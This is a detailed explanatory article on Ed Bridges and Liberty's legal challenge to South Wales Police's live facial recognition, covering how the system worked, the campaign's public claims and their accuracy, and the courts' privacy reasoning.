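# Ed Bridges and Liberty's legal challenge to South Wales Police facial recognition

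## How Ed Bridges came to sue South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police for using live facial recognition on people in the street. This software compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a list of wanted faces. The judgments in his case call it automated facial recognition, or AFR. Liberty, an independent membership organisation that campaigns for civil liberties, acted as his solicitors.

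The claim was a judicial review, a court case about whether a public body acted lawfully. A two-judge Divisional Court of the High Court rejected the whole claim in *R -v- The Chief Constable of South Wales Police and others* [2019] EWHC 2341 (Admin). Eleven months later, the Court of Appeal allowed Bridges's appeal on three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). It declared that the force's scanning had interfered with private life without a sufficient basis in law, that its written assessment of the risks to people's data fell short of the Data Protection Act 2018, and that the force had not met its statutory duty to consider discrimination.

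### How AFR Locate worked

South Wales Police led the national trials of facial recognition, using NEC's NeoFace Watch software. Bridges challenged the force's use of AFR Locate, the live system, but not AFR Identify, which compared still pictures of unknown suspects with the force's custody photographs. The High Court judgment, *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (Haddon-Cave and Swift, 2019), describes in some detail how AFR Locate worked.

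Before each deployment, officers compiled a watchlist, the set of face images that the system would look for. Most were custody photographs. A list could include people wanted on warrants, people who had escaped from custody, suspects, missing or vulnerable people, and people of possible interest for intelligence purposes. The offences involved did not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness. The software turned each image into a biometric template, a set of numbers that a computer can use to compare one face with others. The technology could hold 2,000 images. Haddon-Cave and Swift wrote that lists in practice covered 400 to 800 people, but some were longer. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018), a Cardiff University study that the Home Office made a condition of its funding, recorded 1,261 people on the list for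 a rugby match against Georgia.

Police mounted the cameras on vans, poles or posts. The software detected and isolated each face in the live footage, then extracted a template from it. It could process up to five faces a frame at ten frames a second, or 50 faces a second, though several of those might belong to one person. The force had begun with settings that allowed up to 300. Davies and colleagues observed that the equipment lagged and froze in dense crowds, and officers cut the settings several times.

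The software then compared each template from the street with those on the watchlist and produced a similarity score, which in NEC's system ran from 0 to 1. NEC did not tell the police or the evaluators how it calculated the score. If the score reached a threshold, which the operators could set, the system produced an alert, signalling a possible match.

Lowering that threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false alerts, in which the system matches two different people. Haddon-Cave and Swift noted that suppliers commonly suggest a false alarm rate of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent. At a rugby international in November 2017, the system scanned about 21,500 faces. If those rates are taken as a share of faces scanned, they would have meant about 21 false alerts, about two, or most likely none, respectively.

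The force's first big deployment was at the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017, where it used NEC's recommended threshold of 0.55. Over four days the system produced 2,632 alerts, and operators confirmed 78 of them. Davies and colleagues blamed the low threshold and the poor photographs on the watchlist. The force then tried 0.60, got very few alerts, and moved to 0.57 and later 0.59. It also stopped using poor photographs, and in the autumn NEC supplied a better algorithm.

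When the system raised an alert, an operator compared the two pictures on a screen and either dismissed the alert or told officers nearby. According to the force, those officers made their own assessment before they approached anyone. Davies and colleagues preferred the term "assisted" facial recognition because of this human involvement. Haddon-Cave and Swift regarded the human check as an important safeguard.

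The last step, deletion, mattered a great deal to Bridges's case. If there was no alert, the system deleted the face image and the template immediately. If there was one, it still deleted the template immediately but could keep the images for up to 24 hours, and the police kept a report with the matched person's name for 31 days. They also kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days. In about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, the system may have scanned around 500,000 faces, the overwhelming majority belonging to people of no interest to the police.

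### Queen Street and the arms fair

Bridges complained of two deployments in particular. On 21 December 2017 the force parked one marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping street in central Cardiff, and ran the system from 8 am to 4 pm, mainly to find prolific offenders. It loaded three watchlists with 919 people in total: one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 suspects, who were in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The system produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. Officers did not intervene in one of the two wrong matches, which suggests that they did in the other.

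Bridges told the BBC for *Facial recognition*, an August 2020 profile, that he was on his lunch break that day. The profile describes him as a 37-year-old father of two who worked in public affairs and had been a Liberal Democrat councillor for Cardiff's Gabalfa ward. In his evidence to the court, he said he was six to ten feet from the van. He said he had seen no signs and received no other warning before he was close to it.

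The second deployment took place on 27 March 2018 outside the Motorpoint Arena, which was hosting a defence industry exhibition that its opponents called the Cardiff Arms Fair. The force pointed to disorder, criminal damage and two hoax bomb calls in earlier years. It aimed the cameras at the entrance from 8.30 am to 4 pm. The watchlists held six people whom police had arrested at the previous year's event, 347 people wanted on warrants and 161 suspects. There were no false alerts and no arrests. The only match correctly identified a woman with an 18-month suspended sentence for a false bomb report at the previous year's fair. Officers passed the information to the event commander and took no further action.

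Bridges was there to protest. He estimated that he stood 25 to 30 metres from the van, and nearer when he walked along the pavement in front of the arena. He did not know the system was in use until he saw the van, and he did not see officers giving out information about it.

The force said it normally publicised deployments with posts on Facebook and Twitter beforehand, large notices on the vans and about 100 metres from the cameras, and postcard-sized notices for passers-by. But one of its inspectors told the court that it was sometimes better to withhold the details of a deployment so that a wanted person would turn up. Haddon-Cave and Swift thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people scanned didn't know about it, so Bridges's account of the two days is plausible.

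The second occasion prompted Bridges to contact Liberty. The van stood across the street from the demonstration, and he told the BBC that the protesters felt the police wanted to deter them.

### Proving a scan that left no trace

Bridges believed that the cameras had scanned him twice, but he could not prove it. He was on neither watchlist, so the system would have deleted any image or template of him within moments to protect passers-by. The camera footage might have shown him in view, but on a 31-day deletion cycle the Queen Street recording would have lasted until about 21 January 2018 and the arms fair recording until about 27 April. He did not announce his challenge until June, and by then the force could not check whether he had been scanned either.

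Bridges's distance from the cameras is some evidence of whether they scanned him, but it is not conclusive. Davies and colleagues reported that the software needed at least 40 pixels between a person's eyes to register a face, so zoom and camera angle mattered as well as distance. Based on distance alone, the Queen Street scan seems the more likely of the two.

The lack of proof that the cameras had recorded Bridges could have ended the case early. Under section 7 of the Human Rights Act 1998, only a "victim" of an unlawful act can sue over it. Jeremy Johnson QC, for the police, said the lack of proof would have been a complete answer to the claim under Article 8, the right to respect for private life, but he did not press the point, for what he called pragmatic reasons. To let the court deal with the legal questions, the force accepted Bridges's evidence that he had been present on both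 days and that the cameras had recorded him. Johnson put it slightly more narrowly, accepting that the system had more likely than not captured and processed Bridges's image on one or other occasion.

Haddon-Cave and Swift said that they would have let the claim proceed without the concession. Bridges had proved that he was reasonably close to the cameras on both days, which they said gave him "a reasonable apprehension that his image may have been captured and processed". He could therefore complain either as an individual who was there or as one of a class of people whom the scanning risked affecting directly. If later courts follow this reasoning, someone who walks past such a camera will not need a record of the scan to sue. But the judges did not have to decide the point once the police had conceded it, so their remarks are persuasive for other courts, not binding.

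### Who paid for the case

Bridges went public with his legal challenge on 13 June 2018. That day, *Cardiff resident launches first UK legal challenge to facial recognition technology* (Gregory, 2018) reported that he had written to the Chief Constable, Matt Jukes, demanding that the force stop using the technology immediately, and that he would go to court if it refused. He asked the public for money through CrowdJustice, a crowdfunding website for legal cases.

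His appeal there, *End lawless and dangerous police use of facial recognition technology* (Bridges, 2018), had a first target of £3,000. He reached it within a week and increased the target to £5,000, and later to £6,000. The appeal eventually raised £9,092 from 420 pledges, an average of about £22. Donations stood at a little over £3,450 on 2 July, according to Liberty's *Cardiff man gets go-ahead to bring first UK legal challenge* (2018), so roughly three-fifths of the money came in afterwards.

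Bridges kept asking for donations as the case went on. In April 2019 he asked for help with the last preparations for the hearing. On 12 September, eight days after he lost, he told donors that he would appeal and would need more money. He made his last request on 11 June 2020, less than two weeks before the appeal hearing, and acknowledged that the pandemic had made times hard for many donors.

The BBC wrote that Bridges had crowdfunded "towards" the costs, and £9,092 would normally cover only a small part of a case with two three-day hearings and a QC. Liberty supplied the solicitors, among them Megan Goulding, and instructed two barristers from Matrix Chambers, Dan Squires QC and Aidan Wills, who appeared in both courts. The parties agreed to bear their own costs for the appeal, and the Court of Appeal made no order on costs. The losing side in English litigation usually pays much of the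 winner's costs, so Bridges gave up money he might otherwise have recovered from the police.

### From the letter to the judgments

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2018 | Bridges announces his letter to the Chief Constable and opens the crowdfunding |
| 2 July 2018 | Liberty reports that the police will not oppose a hearing |
| 3 October 2018 | Bridges files the claim; the court issues it on 18 October |
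| 21–23 May 2019 | The Divisional Court hears the case in Cardiff |
| 4 September 2019 | The Divisional Court dismisses the claim |
| 23–25 June 2020 | The Court of Appeal hears the appeal by video link |
| 11 August 2020 | The Court of Appeal allows the appeal on three of five grounds |

The defendant was the Chief Constable. Jason Beer QC and Francesca Whitelaw replaced Johnson as his barristers for the appeal. The Home Secretary, whose department had helped to pay for the facial recognition trial, joined as an interested party, represented by Richard O'Brien and, on appeal, also by Thomas Yarrow. Two regulators took part as interveners, who can make submissions without being parties to the case. The Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection law, was represented by Gerry Facenna QC and Eric Metcalfe, and supported Bridges's argument that the legal rules were inadequate. Andrew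 Sharland QC acted for the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, with Stephen Kosmin joining him on appeal. The Police and Crime Commissioner for South Wales also intervened in the appeal, through written submissions from Fiona Barton QC.

Bridges asked for damages and for declarations that the force had acted unlawfully. His original claim had four grounds: private life, freedom of expression and assembly, data protection, and the equality duty. He had gone to Liberty because of the police presence at a protest, but he later withdrew the ground on expression and assembly, and no court ruled on whether the cameras had infringed the right to protest.

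Both sides treated the claim as a test case. Jukes said that the force welcomed the court's scrutiny, and a judge gave permission for the judicial review with the parties' consent. Haddon-Cave and Swift praised the parties for co-operating to seek early guidance, before any national roll-out. The parties co-operated only on procedure, and the police and the Home Secretary contested every remaining ground.

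## What Bridges and Liberty told the public, and how the police answered

Bridges and Liberty took their case to the public almost four months before they filed it in court. Liberty argued in *Cardiff resident launches first UK legal challenge to police use of facial recognition technology* (2018) that the cameras violated the privacy of everyone in range, discouraged people from protesting, discriminated against women and people from ethnic minorities, and broke data protection law. It added that no law authorised the cameras, no independent body oversaw them, and the police had introduced them without public debate. The people scanned had not consented, and many did not know they were being scanned.

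Corey Stoughton, Liberty's advocacy director, said that the technology put everyone in "a continuous police line-up". She was comparing it to an identity parade, in which a witness looks for a suspect among a row of mostly innocent people. In the Law Gazette she called it "policing without constraint, not policing by consent", alluding to the British idea that the police depend on public approval. Bridges used the same words in his crowdfunding appeal. Just before the hearing in May 2019, his solicitor, Megan Goulding, said that facial recognition "belongs to a police state", according to the Law Gazette.

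Liberty introduced Bridges as a Cardiff resident who had been doing his Christmas shopping. On the crowdfunding page, he described himself as a father of two, a football fan and a human rights campaigner who had opposed the Cardiff Arms Fair. Some of the press coverage gave less prominence to his politics. Thompson (2019), in *South Wales Police defends use of facial recognition technology in landmark legal challenge*, and Futurism's *Man Takes Police to Court for Scanning His Face Without Consent* called him an office worker.

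The shopping trip made it easy for readers to imagine themselves in his place. Bridges told the BBC that he had left the office to buy presents, and that by the time he could read the words on the van, "I had already had my data captured by it". He couldn't have known that, since the system kept no record of people it didn't match. Liberty was more careful at first, writing in 2018 that he "believes" the cameras had scanned him. By June 2020, after the police had conceded the point for the purposes of the case, Liberty presented the scans as fact.

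### How the police answered

The force was already defending its cameras when Bridges went public. In May 2018 the press reported large numbers of false matches at the previous year's Champions League final. In BBC News' *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*, Chief Constable Matt Jukes said that major sporting events were potential terrorist targets and that the police needed technology to protect such large crowds. He said officers acted only after confirming an identification and had not arrested anyone by mistake. In a statement reproduced in Statewatch's *92% false positive rate for police facial recognition system* (2018), the force added that no member of the public had complained.

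South Wales Police called its use of the technology "lawful and proportionate", according to Biometric Update's *Legal challenge over police use of facial recognition in Wales moves forward*, and Jukes welcomed the court's scrutiny. During the 2019 hearing the force declined to comment and referred the Law Gazette to its website, where it said that the software could identify only people on a watchlist and that using it freed resources for other work. After the High Court ruled, an official quoted in Land Mobile's *South Wales Police's facial recognition use deemed lawful* said that the police grant had fallen by a third and that the force needed such technology to have any hope of maintaining police numbers.

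The live cameras led to their first arrest, of a wanted domestic violence offender, on 31 May 2017. According to Haddon-Cave and Swift, by the time of the High Court hearing the trial had led to arrests or other formal outcomes in 37 cases where existing methods had failed to find the person. With roughly 50 deployments, that averaged less than one case per deployment.

The force's best-known figure, 450 arrests in nine months, came from AFR Identify, the still-picture system that Bridges's claim did not cover. The force linked the arrests to that system in its statement, but BBC News and Hudson (2018), in *Facial recognition proves 'more than a match' as jail sentences handed to offenders*, gave the total without separating the two systems, so readers could easily have credited the live cameras with all 450 arrests.

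The police also had good grounds for calling the deployments overt. Haddon-Cave and Swift found that the force had used the cameras openly on both days Bridges complained about, "with significant public engagement". In law, surveillance is covert only if the police carry it out in a way calculated to keep people unaware of it, so a deployment can be overt even if most passers-by never notice the van. Bridges's complaint that the police gave no warning may well have been true of his own experience, but it did not fairly describe the force's usual practice. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the public approved, because people who don't know about a scan can't complain about it.

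### Were nine in ten matches wrong?

The campaign told the public that 91 per cent of the force's matches were wrong, and that it had wrongly identified 2,451 people. The figures came from *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018) by Big Brother Watch, another civil liberties group, which had obtained them from the force through freedom of information requests. The arithmetic is correct, since 2,451 of the 2,685 alerts between 29 May 2017 and 11 March 2018 were false.

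Most of those errors came from one event, the Champions League final. Subtracting the force's figures for the final, which BBC News reported, from the overall totals gives the results for the other deployments.

| Deployments | Alerts | Correct | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final | 2,470 | 173 | 2,297 | 93% |
| All others to 11 March 2018 | 215 | 61 | 154 | 72% |
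| Total | 2,685 | 234 | 2,451 | 91% |

The final thus accounted for 94 per cent of the false alerts. The force blamed poor photographs from UEFA, Interpol and other agencies, and the fact that this was its first major use of the system. The exact numbers are uncertain, because Davies and colleagues counted more alerts at the same event but fewer than half as many confirmed matches. On either count, false alerts far outnumbered correct ones, and they were still the majority across the later deployments combined.

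The share of correct alerts varied widely between events. All six were correct at a Liam Gallagher concert, ten of 17 at an Elvis festival in Porthcawl, and five of 51 at a heavyweight boxing match. On the two days that Bridges complained about, nine of the 11 alerts were correct, so the 91 per cent figure is a poor guide to how the system performed when he encountered it.

The figure is also a share of alerts, not of faces scanned. The force did not routinely record how many faces it scanned, so nobody can calculate an overall error rate per face, but Wales's four autumn rugby internationals in 2017 allow a rough estimate. According to Hudson, they produced 15 correct alerts and 71 false ones, so 83 per cent were false. If the system scanned about 21,500 faces at each match, as it did at one of them, it produced about one false alert for every 1,200 faces. Very few people in a rugby crowd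 are on a watchlist, so even a low error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

Bridges and Liberty gave only the share of alerts that were wrong. This figure shows how far an officer should trust an alert, and the system did badly on it. Someone who wants to know how likely the cameras are to mistake them for a suspect needs the share of scanned faces that were wrongly flagged, which was far lower.

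They also treated each false alert as a person "wrongly identified". The system can scan the same face more than once, so the 2,451 false alerts may have involved fewer people. The police stopped 31 innocent people and asked them to prove who they were, about one for every 79 false alerts and about twice the number of arrests (15). Big Brother Watch wrongly gave those arrests as 0.005 per cent of matches; the correct figure is about 0.6 per cent.

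### Storage, dates and the missing law

Bridges told donors that the police were using the technology to "scan and store" the faces of thousands of people. Liberty said that the force kept images of all passers-by for 31 days, whether or not they matched anyone. The force did keep ordinary camera footage for that long, but the system deleted unmatched face images and templates at once. In August 2020 the BBC reported that Bridges thought the force had explained this badly to the public.

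People who set off a false alert may have had more to worry about than Liberty suggested. Big Brother Watch reported in May 2018 that the force was keeping their pictures for 12 months. The judges described a 24-hour limit, but they took it from procedures that the force published in November 2018, five months after the campaign began. The two accounts could both be right if the force had shortened the limit by then.

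Bridges also wrote that South Wales Police had been using the technology in public since June 2015, but the force first used it at the end of May 2017. Leicestershire Police used it in June 2015, at the Download music festival. In its announcement, published on the same day as Bridges's appeal, Liberty correctly stated that three British forces had used the technology since June 2015, and South Wales Police since May 2017. Bridges probably combined these two statements by mistake.

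The claim that no law covered the cameras went back to the policing minister, Nick Hurd, who told Parliament in September 2017 that there was "no legislation regulating the use of CCTV cameras with facial recognition". No Act dealt specifically with the technology, but data protection law and a statutory code on surveillance cameras applied to it. The Information Commissioner and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner also had oversight powers, although the latter had questioned the legal basis for facial recognition. Bridges was wrong to say that Parliament had not debated the subject, since Big Brother Watch had already reported a short debate in the House of Lords. The main question for the courts was whether the general law was enough without an Act specifically for these cameras.

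Liberty's claim of bias against women and ethnic minorities rested on studies of other facial recognition systems. Big Brother Watch acknowledged that nobody had tested the software used in South Wales for such bias.

### The protest argument

The campaign drew its most political argument from the arms fair. Liberty said that people who see a facial recognition van at a demonstration will realise that the police are watching and can identify them, and that some will stay away as a result. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Bridges wrote that the van seemed "aimed at discouraging us from lawfully exercising our right to protest". Joseph Cannataci, the UN special rapporteur on privacy, also criticised the deployment, saying he found it difficult to see how technology that might identify every participant in a peaceful demonstration could be necessary or proportionate.

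There was some evidence for the effect. Big Brother Watch had seen demonstrators write online that they felt targeted. In a post for Liberty, *The fight to protect our rights from facial recognition is more important than ever*, Couchman (2019) cited a London Policing Ethics Panel finding that 40 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 would completely avoid events where the police used facial recognition. People may not act as they tell surveys they expect to.

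The evidence that the police meant to deter protesters was weaker. Only six of the 514 people on that day's watchlists were listed because of the previous year's fair. Haddon-Cave and Swift accepted that the force was trying to protect the public and find suspects. But a van parked opposite a demonstration might deter people whatever the police intended.

Bridges had originally included this argument in his claim under Articles 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect freedom of expression and assembly, but he withdrew that ground. Haddon-Cave and Swift noted the withdrawal in a footnote, and the Court of Appeal wrote only that the ground "has not been pursued". Neither court gave a reason. When Bridges told donors in April 2019 what he would ask the High Court to decide, he mentioned only privacy. Yet protest remained part of the public campaign. Two days after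 the High Court ruling, Couchman warned that people might stay away from demonstrations, and in August 2020 Bridges was still describing the van as an attempt to deter protesters.

### From stopping one force to banning the technology

Bridges's letter of June 2018 concerned only one police force and gave it 14 days to reply. By October he was promising donors that "together we will end police use" of facial recognition in public places. Liberty then began campaigning for an outright ban. On 4 September 2019, the day Bridges lost in the High Court, Liberty (2019) announced that its petition to the Government had passed 5,000 signatures in less than a week. Liberty must therefore have opened the petition before the judgment, so its demand for a ban was not simply a reaction to defeat.

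Liberty did not want regulation instead. Couchman argued that a law on facial recognition would not remove the threat to people's rights and would give the state and private companies "unprecedented control over our lives". She also expected the police to extend the technology from serious crimes to minor ones, as public authorities had done with earlier surveillance powers. Liberty also objected to accurate software. Stoughton had told the Law Gazette in 2018 that the media liked stories about inaccuracy, but that an accurate system "would be even worse", because the state could then constantly check people's presence in public.

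By the time of the appeal in June 2020, Liberty had made discrimination its main complaint, up from third of four two years earlier. Liberty (2020) called the technology discriminatory in its headline and linked the case to the Black Lives Matter protests. It also pointed out that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had stopped supplying facial recognition to police forces two weeks before the hearing. Those decisions showed that concern about bias had spread to the industry, but they had no direct effect on South Wales Police, which used NEC's software.

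A judicial review could not give Liberty the ban it wanted. If Bridges won, the force would have to stop any use the court found unlawful, but it could resume once it had fixed the faults. Only Parliament could ban the technology outright. Haddon-Cave and Swift warned that they could say little about future deployments, because whether a deployment is proportionate usually depends on the facts of the case.

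Bridges's lawyers argued for something narrower than Liberty's campaign did. Dan Squires QC told the High Court that lawful use would require rules on when and where the police could deploy the cameras, where the watchlist pictures came from and how long the police could keep the data. He suggested limiting the cameras to places such as airports and large public gatherings, and the watchlists to "serious criminals at large". Liberty's Couchman rejected regulation as a solution. Squires also argued in the High Court that the police had no legal power to use the system at all, but by the time the case reached the Court of Appeal, both sides accepted that the police had that power.

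## Whether the scanning broke the right to privacy

Article 8 lets a public authority interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. Bridges first had to show that the cameras interfered with his private life. If they did, the scanning was lawful only if the police had a legal power to do it, published rules limited that power, and the interference was proportionate.

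### Did a momentary scan interfere with private life?

Dan Squires QC argued that the police took a unique identifier from Bridges without his consent while he was going about lawful activities in public and under no suspicion. Jeremy Johnson QC replied for the police that people in the street can expect cameras to record them for crime prevention. He argued that a scan no officer could see, and that the system deleted almost at once, was too slight to engage Article 8, much like taking a photograph. He had some support in *Wood*, a case about police photographing a man in the street, in which Lord Justice Laws had said that the "bare act of taking pictures" did not interfere with private life without some aggravating circumstance.

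Haddon-Cave and Swift rejected the comparison, because AFR Locate also measured the face and checked the measurements against a list. They thought a facial template was closer to a fingerprint. The European Court of Human Rights had held that fingerprints contain unique information about a person in *S v United Kingdom*, a case about police keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had been arrested but not convicted. Haddon-Cave and Swift pointed out that anyone can see a face or the ridges on a fingertip, but that both are still precise identifiers.

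The quick deletion of the data also made no difference, because Article 8 applies as soon as the police gather the information. The judges were extending the reasoning in *S*, where the law had set no time limit on keeping the records, to data that existed only for a moment. They relied on an earlier European case about intercepted communications, which treated gathering, keeping and using information as separate interferences. The Information Commissioner and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner agreed that Article 8 applied.

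Although Bridges lost in 2019, he established that the cameras interfere with the private life of everyone they scan. The police accepted this part of the ruling on appeal, according to Deka Chambers' *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable South Wales Police* (2020), an article by Thomas Yarrow, one of the Home Secretary's barristers.

### Did the police need a specific statute?

Squires argued that the police had no power to use the system because no statute specifically authorised it. The police and the Home Secretary relied on the common law, the law that judges have developed through their decisions. It gives constables a duty to prevent and detect crime, and the power to take steps to do so. Courts had already held that this power covered photographing people in public and storing information about them.

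But the common law does not authorise "intrusive methods" of getting information. Haddon-Cave and Swift took this to mean physical intrusion, such as entering a home or touching someone's body. The police need statutory powers to take fingerprints because doing so by force would otherwise be an assault. Because a camera touches nobody, the judges held that the common law was enough, and that the scanning was "no more intrusive than the use of CCTV in the streets".

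That remark seems to conflict with their finding that the system goes much further than a photograph, although they were using "intrusive" in a narrow, physical sense. It also means that the police may need less legal authority to take an identifier from a distance than by hand. Bridges's lawyers disagreed in their written case for the appeal. Squires, Wills and Goulding's *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (2020) argued that collecting biometric data on a mass scale, without people's knowledge or co-operation, was in some ways more intrusive than taking fingerprints. The lawyers had dropped their demand for a statute and accepted that police could lawfully use the technology if strict enough rules governed it.

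### Did published rules limit the power enough?

The appeal hearing dealt mostly with the rules governing the scanning. An interference with privacy is in accordance with the law only if it is governed by rules that people can find and understand, and that are clear enough to stop officials from acting arbitrarily. Those rules need not be in an Act of Parliament or answer every question in advance. The parties agreed on these principles but disagreed about whether the existing rules met them.

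Bridges asked the High Court to require rules for facial recognition similar to those for fingerprints and DNA under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which has a detailed code of practice. The rules would have limited where the police could use the cameras and allowed their use only when, for example, there was a "real possibility" that the people they sought were nearby. They would also have confined watchlists to "serious criminals at large" and restricted what the police could do with the biometric data.

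The Information Commissioner supported Bridges but was less strict about watchlists than he was. She wanted the law to specify the categories of people on them, without limiting what those categories could be. She also wanted independent authorisation for each use of the system and for decisions about who went on a list.

Haddon-Cave and Swift found that three layers of existing rules were enough. The first was the Data Protection Act 2018, which requires the police to process personal data fairly, for a specific purpose and for no longer than necessary, and allows them to process biometric data to identify people only when strictly necessary. The second was the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which chief constables must take into account. Under the code, any use of facial recognition must be justified and proportionate, and a person must be involved before any decision is made that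 harms someone. The third was the force's own operating procedure, reports on each deployment and policy on sensitive data. The judges thought it neither necessary nor practical for legislation to specify which offences could put someone on a watchlist.

They relied heavily on *R (Catt) v Association of Chief Police Officers*, as did the police and the Home Secretary. Catt was a peace campaigner with no convictions, and the police had recorded his attendance at protests on an "extremism database". In 2015 the Supreme Court held that general data protection law, a police code and official guidance controlled the database well enough. Lord Sumption wrote that no law could cover every situation in advance, and that principles were enough if people could predict how they would apply. The police told the Court of Appeal that the ruling fully answered Bridges's complaint.

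Squires tried to distinguish *Catt* as a case about keeping information, but the court held that it also concerned collecting information. The European Court of Human Rights had since ruled in Catt's favour because keeping the data was disproportionate. It did not decide whether the rules were adequate, a question it had also left open in *S*. Neither judgment therefore settled how precise the rules for facial recognition had to be.

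Jason Beer QC, for the police, proposed a sliding scale on which a more intrusive measure needs more precise rules. Deka Chambers reported that the police placed AFR Locate at the less intrusive end, near ordinary CCTV. Squires and the court accepted the scale, but the court placed AFR Locate between *Catt* and *S*. It considered the system more intrusive than the database in *Catt* because the technology was new, captured the faces of many people who were of no interest to the police, used data that the law treats as sensitive, and worked automatically. The system was less intrusive than the practice in *S*, which involved keeping the fingerprints and DNA of unconvicted people indefinitely. The general principles that had been enough for the database in *Catt* were therefore not enough for AFR Locate.

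### The "who" and "where" gaps

The Court of Appeal found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. When the judges asked Beer at the hearing which rules dealt with these questions, he referred them to several documents. One, a privacy assessment, listed people suspected of an offence, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges considered the first three categories objective, but thought the last could cover anyone who interested the police.

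The force's later data protection impact assessment left that category out, so its documents were inconsistent. In its operating procedure, the force told officers to consider the size of the list, the quality and source of each picture, and the reason for including it, and to leave out most children. It did not explain what would justify including an adult. The force had told the High Court that in practice "intelligence" meant knowing that a particular person was at a particular event, in order to prevent or detect crime. Publishing a rule to that effect might have met part of the Court of Appeal's objection.

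Beer could find even less on where the cameras could be used. The impact assessment said the force had used them at "all event types", from music and sports events to indoor arenas, but this only described what it had done. Officers did not need reasonable grounds to think that anyone on the watchlist would be at the place they chose. Haddon-Cave and Swift had noted that the force generally chose places where it could scan as many faces as possible. A senior officer usually approved each deployment, but the court did not think the officer's rank made up for the lack of criteria.

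The judges expected that a clear rule on who could be listed might largely settle where the cameras could go, since the police would look for people where they expected to find them. They left others to write the rules, either in published local policies or in the national code. They also wanted the rules to require the immediate deletion of unmatched faces, which the force's documents described but did not require. They did not adopt Bridges's proposal to limit watchlists to serious criminals. A force could presumably still list people wanted for minor offences if its published policy allowed it and the deployment was proportionate.

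Haddon-Cave and Swift had said that Bridges could not complain about the watchlists because he was not on one. The Court of Appeal did not address that remark, but its decision depended largely on how the police compiled the lists. Squires, Wills and Goulding had argued that this mattered to people like Bridges because a peaceful protester could not tell from the rules whether the police might list them for intelligence purposes.

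### What the Court of Appeal rejected

Squires also asked the court to consider what would happen if the police connected the software to the country's CCTV network and used it to follow people's movements. He quoted Lord Kerr's view, in an earlier Supreme Court case, that the "potential reach" of a power determines whether it is lawful. The police replied that the claim concerned only South Wales Police's use of AFR Locate. The Court of Appeal agreed with the police, pointing out that Lord Kerr had been in the minority and that it had to judge the interference in the case before it. It did consider how far the rules for the existing system might let officers go, and objected that the intelligence category "could cover anyone".

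TheSurveillance Camera Commissioner and the Police and Crime Commissioner supported the police's argument that the rules were adequate. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner's support was a little surprising, since he had previously said that the legislation was not wholly satisfactory. On appeal, his barrister argued that the case was about local deployments and that local policies could count as law, and the court accepted both points.

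The Information Commissioner relied on *Tele2*, in which the EU's Court of Justice set strict conditions for the mass retention of phone and internet records, including independent review before the authorities could see them. The Court of Appeal found *Tele2* too different, because it involved covert surveillance and specific requirements of EU law, and mainly concerned proportionality.

Squires also argued that the rules gave officers no guidance on how to judge whether a deployment was proportionate, and that people who did not know about a scan could not challenge it. The court replied that data protection law allowed judges to examine whether the scanning was strictly necessary, and that the force had done all it reasonably could to inform the public. The second answer is not very convincing, because the court accepted that many of those scanned probably did not know about it.

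In Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), Yarrow listed six points the police had won under Article 8 and called the result something of a Pyrrhic victory for Bridges. Yarrow had acted for the losing side, and the one point Bridges won was enough to make both deployments unlawful. But Yarrow was right that the court had rejected most of Bridges's broader arguments.

### Was the scanning proportionate?

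Having found the rules inadequate, the Court of Appeal did not need to decide whether the scanning was proportionate, but it did so because it had heard full argument. Its reasoning on this question is therefore persuasive for later courts, not binding. Both courts used a four-part test from the Supreme Court case *Bank Mellat*:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
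2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and that aim?
3. Could the police have used something less intrusive without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the interests of the community?

Bridges did not dispute the first two parts of the proportionality test. On the third, he told the High Court that extra CCTV would have been enough at the arms fair. The judges, Haddon-Cave and Swift, replied that ordinary cameras could not have shown whether anyone there was on a watchlist. They also found the balance fair because the police had used the system openly, for a limited time and in a limited area, and had not wrongly arrested anyone. Bridges objected that the watchlists were not limited to serious crime, but the judges answered that this made no difference to the effect on him.

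On appeal he challenged only the fourth part, arguing that the High Court should have counted the effect on everyone scanned. Squires, Wills and Goulding estimated that each deployment scanned about 12,000 faces and led to an average of 0.88 arrests, or roughly one for every 13,600 scans. Most arrests were for fairly minor offences. Of the two in Queen Street, one was on suspicion of a public order offence and criminal damage, and the other was for breaching a community order. The lawyers argued that if one such arrest could justify 10,000 scans, a hundred could justify a million, and the police could run the cameras permanently in many public places.

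The Court of Appeal accepted that judges may need to count the effect on everyone when someone challenges a general policy or an Act of Parliament. But this ground of appeal concerned two specific deployments, and Bridges had originally complained about the use of the technology "against him". In any case, the court considered the effect on each of the other people as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and held that many negligible effects do not add up to a serious one. It said that assessing proportionality requires judgement and is "not a question of simple multiplication".

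Hugh Tomlinson QC, a member of the same chambers as Bridges's barristers, criticised the court on the legal blog Inforrm for refusing to consider hypothetical uses of the technology. He wrote that new surveillance technology's interference with one person's privacy may be fairly minor, but that the real issue is the interference with large groups or even the whole population. His objection applies at least as strongly to the court's refusal to add up the effects on everyone scanned, because a court that considers one person at a time may miss the harm that mass surveillance does.

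The court's approach was also lopsided. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) describes the court as weighing the system's potentially great benefits against its minor impact on Bridges. The public receives those benefits, so it seems only fair to count the costs to the public as well.

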